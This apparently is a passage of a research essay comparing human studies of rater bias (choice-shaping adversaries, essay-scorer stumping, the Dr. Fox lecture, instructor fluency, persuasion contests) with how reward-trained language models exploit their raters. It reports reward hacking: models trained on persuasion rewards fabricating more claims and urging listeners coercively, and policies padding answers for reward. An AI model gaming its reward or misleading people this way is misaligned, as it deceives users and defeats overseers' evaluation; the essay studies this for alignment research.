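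Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to model the player. From the choices of 484 people who had played with ordinary schedules, it learned to predict a person's next choice based on their previous choices and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, which earned a reward each time the first network chose the target.

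When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50%.

Dezfouli and colleagues considered it infeasible to train the adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and training needs very many samples. Just to choose the final adversary, they compared 18 training settings at nine points each, with 2,000 simulated games at each point, or 324,000 games in total. Playing those games with people would have cost around $210,000 at the rate they paid their participants, about 65 cents a game.

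The first network plays a role like that of the reward model in RLHF. It had a similar weakness, though milder than that of the reward models that exaggerated people's preference for length. The adversary got the network it had trained against to make the target choice 76.4% of the time, and about three quarters of its gain over the baseline carried over to real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from the original 484. They also warn that an adversary can push the network into situations that its data didn't cover, where its predictions are poor.

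The adversary had to find which human tendencies to exploit without being given them. In simulations, it usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on the target, it placed the other option's rewards on trials where the player was unlikely to find them. Some simulated players tried the other option, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other option for the trial when they went back.

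These tactics depended heavily on the player. Each adversary scored more than 73% against the player it was trained for, but the one trained for people scored only 55.2% against a Q-learner, and the one trained for Q-learning scored 58.1% against the network that imitated people.

The same method worked in two other tasks, with varying success. In a test of attention with 350 trials, an adversary that could only rearrange the order of the stimuli raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, an adversary that tried to maximize its own earnings repaid investors generously at first to win their trust, then kept more and more of the money.

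### What human designers achieved

The competition tested its entries on 3,521 people, each playing against one design. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded that quantitative models shaped choices more successfully than qualitative psychological principles. According to Technion UK (2025), the CATIE model won, ahead of Q-learning. CATIE was the wrong model in the earlier simulations only because the simulated player was a Q-learner.

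But the winner only narrowly beat schedules designed by intuition. Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then PhD students in computational neuroscience, entered fixed schedules based on a few rules of thumb. They put the target's rewards early, to make a good first impression, and left many of the other option's rewards until the end. They also placed some of those rewards on trials right after the target had given a reward, because they expected people to rarely switch straight after winning. Their better schedule produced about 64% target choices, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, and did not differ significantly from the winner.

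Their adaptive entry did better still. When the designers tested their schedules on colleagues, the colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that a pattern might attract people even if it brought no extra reward, and built an algorithm called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick) to use this. RaCaS first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that an attentive player can keep discovering the new rule. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target.

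In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that players chose the target 69.8% of the time against RaCaS. Two slightly different versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. The paper's confidence intervals imply that the best fixed schedule scored about 65%.

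| Design tested on people | How the designers found it | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Intuition | About 64% |
| Fixed schedule, winner of its track | Quantitative model | About 65% |
| Adaptive schedule, RaCaS | Intuition | 69.8% |
| Adaptive schedule, from the separate study by Dezfouli and colleagues | Reinforcement learning against a model of people | 70% |

RaCaS and the trained adversary therefore did almost equally well. They were tested in separate experiments, but both experiments used the same rules and recruited paid workers on the same website. RaCaS players' scores varied by about 17 percentage points, so with 262 players for one design and 157 for the other, the true difference could be about three points in either direction.

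This weakens one version of the claim about slow human adaptation. Two students found an exploit as strong as one found by reinforcement learning, using some informal testing. The restraint of job applicants and dice players therefore doesn't show that people lack the insight to go further. The designers of RaCaS set out to exploit a bias, had months to think, and didn't have to lie to anyone. They also wrote their idea into a program, which applied it perfectly on every trial.

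The game also gives everyone the same 25 rewards per side, so an optimizer cannot keep adding more of whatever works, the way a language model can keep lengthening its answers. The results are therefore good evidence about who can discover a bias, but weak evidence of how far an optimizer would push a cue it could use without limit. Search might also improve on RaCaS, since its designers chose several of its settings arbitrarily.

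Players' preference for the target reduced their rewards. Those who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect by choosing at random. The least biased players, who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time, won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Some of that difference may reflect how each person approached the game.

### Experts who tried to fool an essay scorer

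People have also deliberately tried to exploit a judge of writing. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) studied how the essay-grading program e-rater might fail if a high-stakes exam relied on it alone. Writing specialists, linguists, and experts in testing and software wrote essays they thought would trick the program into giving too high or too low a score. Human readers also scored the essays, according to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers.

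One weakness was repetition. A later summary, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), reports that newer versions of the program flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters instead.

The study shows what changes when people know that a judge has flaws and are allowed to look for them. Ordinary students, who want a good grade and may not know how the grading program works, would probably find fewer of its weaknesses. Because the judge was a program, the study isn't evidence about how far people can exploit a human reader.

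### Paid persuaders against language models

In persuasion, people have to carry out a strategy themselves, one message at a time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to influence others who were taking a ten-question quiz for money. On each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Other quiz takers chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or took the quiz alone.

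| Measure | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer the persuader argued for | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Its advantage in compliance was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right answers (3.5 points), where human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time.

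But the quiz takers adapted. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but compliance with its advice fell by about one point with each further question, while the humans' success stayed constant. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a false argument from Claude followed its advice less often afterwards. A fixed reward model can't adapt in this way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the first experiment's human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people.

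Stronger human opponents also lost to AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models and people held text conversations with British participants and tried to change their views on political issues. The debaters could win bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies was as persuasive as the average AI.

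The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
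|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

After coaching, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but coaching improved their persuasiveness by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. They had seen what worked but couldn't do enough of it. The increase implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the unrestricted AI made about 37. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed.

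Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well. Claim count is probably not the whole explanation, since the slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, far more than the coached debaters, but was only as persuasive as they were. The two teams' findings on style also differ. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" might explain some of its success, but the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested used fewer such words than people did.

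Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A policy rewarded for changing minds would therefore gain by making more claims, and these listeners would do little to discourage false ones.

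Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that effects varied widely between studies, with models sometimes less persuasive than people, and attributed much of the variation to context.

### Persuasion before and after reward-based training

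The researchers instructed the AI models in these contests to persuade, but did not train them on the participants' responses. The models' advantage therefore shows what a fast and knowledgeable writer can do, but doesn't isolate the effect of optimization. Isolating it requires comparing the same model with and without a reward for persuasion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real listeners. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a form of best-of-n sampling.

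Using a reward model to choose among replies raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average for two open Llama models, and the smaller model went from about 6 points to 9. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that those models wrote more uniform replies, which left the reward model less variety to choose from.

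Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive dialogues made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Selection by reward, not imitation, produced the gain in persuasion and the loss of accuracy.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Both results come from fairly weak optimization. Choosing the best of 12 replies adds at most about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per reply. If predicted persuasiveness is normally distributed, the chosen reply is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

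Companies can also train a policy on how people actually behave. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained on measured ad performance. In a large randomized test, advertisers with access to the model got significantly higher click-through rates, and each created about three more ad variations. A company with this much traffic can learn from far more human responses than Dezfouli and colleagues, who had 484 players. However, click-through rates don't measure whether the ads became more accurate or more useful.

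*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to update the policy itself, and this stronger optimization changed behavior much more. The only reward was how far a simulated listener changed its belief. With a stubborn listener, the shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.86 for a smaller one. In debates about cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six after 100 updates. The models also became more coercive, urging listeners outright to update their beliefs.

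No person took part in those games, so some of the gain may come from weaknesses that only the simulated listeners had. This could also explain why fabrication spread so far in the games, even though telling a model to fabricate brought no benefit with real listeners. But the participants who talked with the debaters and AI models rarely noticed false claims either, so human listeners might not have discouraged fabrication much more than the simulated ones did.

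## Which human findings understate the effect, and which do not?

A human study understates how much a bias affects a trained model when the people being rated move the cue less than training would. How far people move a cue depends largely on how hard they try to exploit the rater. The table below sorts human studies by this effort, which ranges from nobody trying to people earning money for beating the rater. Direction is whether raters reward more or less of a cue, and the total effect is the whole gain from the bias (sensitivity times displacement).

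| Who produced the work | Does the direction carry over to a policy? | Does the sensitivity carry over? | Does the total effect carry over? | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performers who were not trying to exploit the rater | Usually, if researchers control for quality | Poorly, because cue and quality rise together | No | Understates the most |
| An experimenter, who scripted it | Yes, for similar raters | Yes, between the levels tested | Only if the policy moves as far as the script did | Either direction |
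| Performers with incentives and feedback | Yes, but a lack of change proves little | Seldom, because few studies record how far the cue moved | No | Understates |
| People told or paid to beat the rater | Yes | Only if the study records how far the cue moved | Nearly, if they can change the cue freely | Understates slightly |
| Survivors of long competition | Yes | Partly, because raters may have adapted | Nearly | Understates slightly, or overstates if quality also improved |

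### Ratings of ordinary teaching

Most evidence about students' ratings of university teachers comes from ordinary classes, where nobody set out to test a cue. To find out whether students learn more from highly rated teachers, researchers compare sections of the same course that have different teachers but the same exam. If good ratings reflect good teaching, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

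*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) collected 97 studies and found a correlation of 0.23 between student ratings and learning. The correlation was 0.12 in the studies that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, and 0.30 in the rest. A 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, which defenders of student ratings have long cited, found a correlation of 0.43.

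Even these figures may be too high, since most of the studies compared only a few sections. With ten sections, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations. After correcting for this, Uttl and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.12 across all the studies. For the studies that controlled for prior knowledge or ability, the estimate was −0.06, which is not significantly different from zero.

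A correlation of 0.12 means that learning accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings between sections. Some of the rest may come from cues that a teacher could exploit, but these studies don't show which cues, or how much a teacher would gain by changing them.

Even when a study identifies a cue, the cue can look trivial because people naturally differ so little in it. Suppose a cue explains 1% of the variation in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. If raters reward the cue itself, a policy that moves it by four standard deviations gains 0.4 standard deviations in rating, which would lift an average performance above 66% of the others. If the cue explained 4% of the variation, the same move would lift it above 79%. Studies of people who aren't trying to exploit a bias therefore understate its effect the most, because the share of variation explained depends on how much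 performers already differ, and a policy can move the cue far beyond that range.

Multiplying a correlation observed in natural data by how far a policy shifts the feature can overstate the effect, because the correlation may include credit for quality. In the school essays, the correlation between length and score would predict a gain of 1.8 standard deviations for a policy that made its answers 4.5 standard deviations longer. The padding trial, which added length but no content, implies a gain of only about 0.3 standard deviations.

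The relationship between ratings and quality can also depend on when researchers measure quality. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) discusses two studies of students whom universities had randomly assigned to teachers, one of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy and the other of about 1,200 at Bocconi University in Italy. In each, the researchers predicted students' grades from their backgrounds and credited the teacher with any difference between predicted and actual grades.

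Highly rated teachers added more to grades in their own courses but less to grades in the later courses that built on those. Kornell and Hausman suggest that the best teachers may make a course difficult in useful ways, which students dislike at the time. If so, a policy that learned to teach from students' ratings might raise scores on the next exam while leaving students less prepared for later courses.

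### The Dr. Fox lecture

An experimenter who scripts a performance can change a cue and track what else changes with it. The best-known scripted study of teaching is the Dr. Fox study, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. They hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, and gave him an impressive, invented biography. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they wanted to test whether an impressive enough lecture could make experienced students feel they had learned something even if the content was meaningless.

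The lecture consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions, jokes and references to unrelated topics. Fifty-five people in three groups heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Armstrong (1980) describes an hour-long talk with half an hour for discussion. The listeners found it clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

However, the questionnaire asked whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and stimulated his listeners' thinking. As a commenter points out in *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an enthusiastic speaker can deserve some of this praise even if he makes no sense. Some listeners did sense a problem, including one who thought a few more phrases would have tied the speaker's ideas together.

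The researchers didn't ask the listeners whether they had learned anything, so the study shows that a questionnaire about style can miss a complete lack of content. They also had no ordinary lecture for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much the actor's delivery added to his ratings.

Ware and Williams (1974) then ran a controlled version, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, in which the same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures contained 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and the actor gave each version once with enthusiasm and humor and once without. The researchers randomly divided 207 students into six groups, each of which watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

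| Measure | 26 teaching points | 14 teaching points | 4 teaching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, expressive delivery | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat delivery | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |
| Test score, expressive delivery | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test score, flat delivery | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

Expressive delivery raised ratings by an average of 17.5 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations. But it also raised test scores by about 0.7 standard deviations, so the lecturer deserved some of the increase in ratings. The students may have learned more, or they may have tried harder on the test, a possibility that Ware and Williams left open.

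A fairer estimate of the bias comes from comparing an expressive lecture that made 4 teaching points with a flat one that made 26, because both led to the same average test score of 9.5. The expressive lecture received 5.2 more rating points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, although the study was too small to establish a difference of that size. Treating the whole 1.3 standard deviations as rater bias might therefore overstate the bias about threefold.

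The ratings were also less sensitive to content when the delivery was expressive. Increasing the number of teaching points from 4 to 26 raised the flat lecture's rating by 14.3 points but the expressive lecture's by only 4.1. If readers of a model's answers respond the same way, a policy whose style is already polished will gain little from adding substance.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they tried leaving out the flattering introduction, reversing the wording of the questions and warning students not to agree with every statement. They also showed the video to graduate students who had studied game theory. The students enjoyed the lecture and rated it favourably throughout, but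 almost all of them said no when asked whether they had learned anything from it.

### Fluent lectures and harder classes

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues tested how much a lecturer's fluency affects ratings. An instructor recorded the same one-minute script twice, first facing the camera and speaking confidently without notes, then hunched over a desk, reading from notes, stumbling over words and pausing awkwardly. Students rated the fluent version 4.2 out of 5 and the hesitant one 1.5, but remembered about the same amount from both. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they did.

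Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues followed this up in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* with a more realistic 22-minute lecture, in which students saw animated slides and heard the instructor but did not see her. In the first experiment, with 70 usable participants, a fluent voice raised ratings of the instructor's overall effectiveness by 1.26 standard deviations. Test scores were almost identical, at 66% after the fluent lecture and 65% after the hesitant one.

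This time, students expected to score 62% after either version. They rated the fluent instructor more highly but didn't think they had learned more from her. Other experiments did find an effect on confidence. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning* found one using a 31-minute lecture, and *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) concludes from earlier work that fluency often makes students overestimate their learning without affecting what they learn.

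Students sometimes prefer the less effective teaching. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared lectures with active classes in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided 149 students into two groups, and each group had one class of each kind. Both kinds of class used the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems as fluently as possible. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups and then received the solution.

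Students felt they had learned less after the active class than after the lecture, by 0.56 standard deviations, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of ordinary courses, found a similar difference in perceptions. In courses with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of it.

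With only two kinds of class to choose from, a displacement of four standard deviations isn't possible, but training can still make the preferred kind almost universal. Suppose a policy plans lessons, half of which are lectures before training, and its reward is how much students feel they have learned, in standard deviations. If lectures score 0.56 higher on this measure and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a lecture by e^5.6, or about 270, so more than 99% of the lessons become lectures. Average felt learning rises by 0.28 standard deviations, while average test scores fall by 0.23.

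But other students may prefer active classes. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests after the active session, and this time they also rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, so the format may have seemed less strange to them. A policy that learned from their ratings would plan more active sessions.

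Scripted experiments are therefore the best source for a rater's sensitivity, provided the raters resemble those who will judge the policy. They are less reliable for estimating the total effect. The Dr. Fox lecture removed all useful content, which few lecturers or trained models would do. The hesitant instructor in the 2013 video was probably much worse than an ordinary lecturer, so the gap of 2.7 points mostly shows how much a very bad delivery lowers ratings. An average lecturer would gain much less by becoming more fluent.

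### When performers try to win

Performers with incentives and feedback respond to raters, but sometimes only a little. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a finding that a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, many of them because students complain. These teachers moved towards what students preferred, perhaps against their own judgement. By contrast, ratings of the teachers Marsh and Hocevar followed hardly changed, but a lack of adaptation doesn't show that the bias is small.

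When a researcher tells or pays people to beat a rater, they already know that it may be possible and have permission to try, which removes two of the main reasons for holding back. In the reward-placement game, the two students who designed RaCaS did about as well as an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. A study with participants like these could estimate the total effect on a policy quite well.

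Studies that allow people to exploit a bias still understate the effect if people can't change the cue as freely as a model can. People told to fake a personality test did not raise their scores much more than real applicants did, and the coached debaters could not write as fast as the AI. In the earlier example, where a policy gained 0.8 points from a bias and a person gained 0.1, determined people who moved the cue by two standard deviations would still gain only 0.4.

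Long competition can lead a group to exploit a bias more fully than its members would alone, as it did with the advisers and baseball catchers. Comparing the survivors with beginners may even overstate the effect of the bias, because competition also rewards real skill, such as a catcher's ability to get real strikes called correctly. But human findings may understate the effect on a new reward model if raters have learned to resist the best-known tricks, because the model might not have.

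### When a human finding overstates the effect

A lecturer can impress people with gestures, posture, looks and tone of voice. A model that only writes text has none of these, so human findings that depend on them may not apply to it at all. However, the lecturer doesn't need to be in the room, since the actor's lecture impressed students on video and the fluent instructor got higher ratings even when students could only hear her.

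Fluency may have had a smaller effect when students could only hear the lecturer. It added about 1.3 points, assuming the voice-only ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, compared with 2.7 when students could see her. But the voice-only lecture was also 21 minutes longer and had animated slides, which might explain the whole difference.

In *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) combined 38 results on how well people can predict outcomes from less than five minutes of someone's behavior. The predictions were about equally accurate whether they came from the face, speech, body or tone of voice, which also suggests that no single channel is essential. This is evidence about accuracy rather than bias. None of the lecture experiments compared fluent and hesitant writing, so experiments with written answers,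 such as those on assertiveness by Hosking and colleagues, are a better guide to chatbots.

A human finding can also overstate the effect if its raters were untrained or caught off guard. Dr. Fox's first listeners had no reason to suspect a trick and weren't asked about learning. Peer and Babad found that warning students about one kind of bias hardly changed the ratings, while asking a more direct question produced a very different answer. Companies that train language models can give their raters detailed instructions, ask them to check particular facts, and have them judge many answers from the same model. If this makes raters less sensitive to style, experiments with unprepared students will overstate the bias.

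However, expertise offers only limited protection. The reviewers in the padding trial were experienced researchers judging a familiar kind of document, and they still preferred the padded versions. Ordinary chatbot users also receive no training, so findings on unprepared students may apply better to models trained on thumbs-up ratings than to those trained on professional ratings.

Some cues soon reach a limit. Speakers can't improve their fluency by hesitating less once they have stopped hesitating, but a writer can always add another paragraph. The raters' scale also has a limit. The fluent instructor in the 2013 video already scored 4.2 out of 5, so no lecturer could have scored more than 0.8 points higher.

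The benefits of a cue can also level off. *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) reports three experiments on online teaching with a total of 1,465 people. Expressive teachers got better ratings, and their students learned more, up to a ceiling. Offering students a reward for doing well, or telling them the teacher was prestigious, raised achievement to the same level. Perhaps expressive teaching works mainly by motivating students, in which case it would add little for those who are already motivated.

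These results also mean that expressive teaching deserves part of the higher rating it gets, as in the experiment by Ware and Williams. But this may depend on the students, because *Instructors' expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners' prior knowledge is low* found that expressive teaching can make beginners learn less.

### One finding scaled to a policy

The voice-only experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a policy might gain. Students learned about equally from the two versions, so almost all of the 1.26-standard-deviation difference in ratings can count as bias. The researchers did not measure how much ordinary lecturers vary in fluency, so the estimate has to assume how far apart the two versions were. The assumption here is that the hesitant version was two standard deviations below average in fluency and the fluent version was one above.

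If ratings rise linearly with fluency, each standard deviation of fluency adds 1.26 / 3 = 0.42. An average lecturer who becomes half a standard deviation more fluent gains 0.21. A policy that moves an equivalent cue by four standard deviations gains 1.68, eight times as much. If raters' scores varied normally and independently, they would prefer the policy's new outputs to its old ones about 88% of the time.

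Now suppose that each increase in fluency earns less than the one before:

rating = k × (1 − e^(−z/c)),

where z is fluency relative to the average lecturer and c sets how quickly the curve flattens. The constant k keeps the gap between the two recorded versions at 1.26. With c = 2, the slope halves every 1.4 standard deviations, and with c = 1, it halves every 0.7.

| Response curve | Lecturer's gain from moving 0.5 standard deviations | Policy's gain from moving 4 standard deviations | Policy's gain divided by lecturer's |
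|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.21 | 1.68 | 8 |
| Moderate flattening (c = 2) | 0.13 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| Rapid flattening (c = 1) | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

With moderate flattening, the experiment's result of 1.26 combines the fluent version's 0.23 advantage over an average lecture with a 1.03 penalty for hesitant delivery. The experiment would then overstate the policy's gain by a factor of 2.4, and a study of lecturers who moved half a standard deviation would understate it by a factor of almost four, even if each study measured its own effect correctly.

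Flattening also reduces how far a policy would move under a given KL penalty. A penalty of β = 0.105 would stop it at four standard deviations on the straight line, at about 1.4 with moderate flattening, and at 0.8 with rapid flattening. The gains in the two flattened cases would be 0.30 and 0.10, only 2.3 and 1.4 times the lecturer's.

But if the reward model has learned a straight line, the policy will still move four standard deviations and gain 1.68 in reward, although human raters would give it only 0.52 or 0.18 more.
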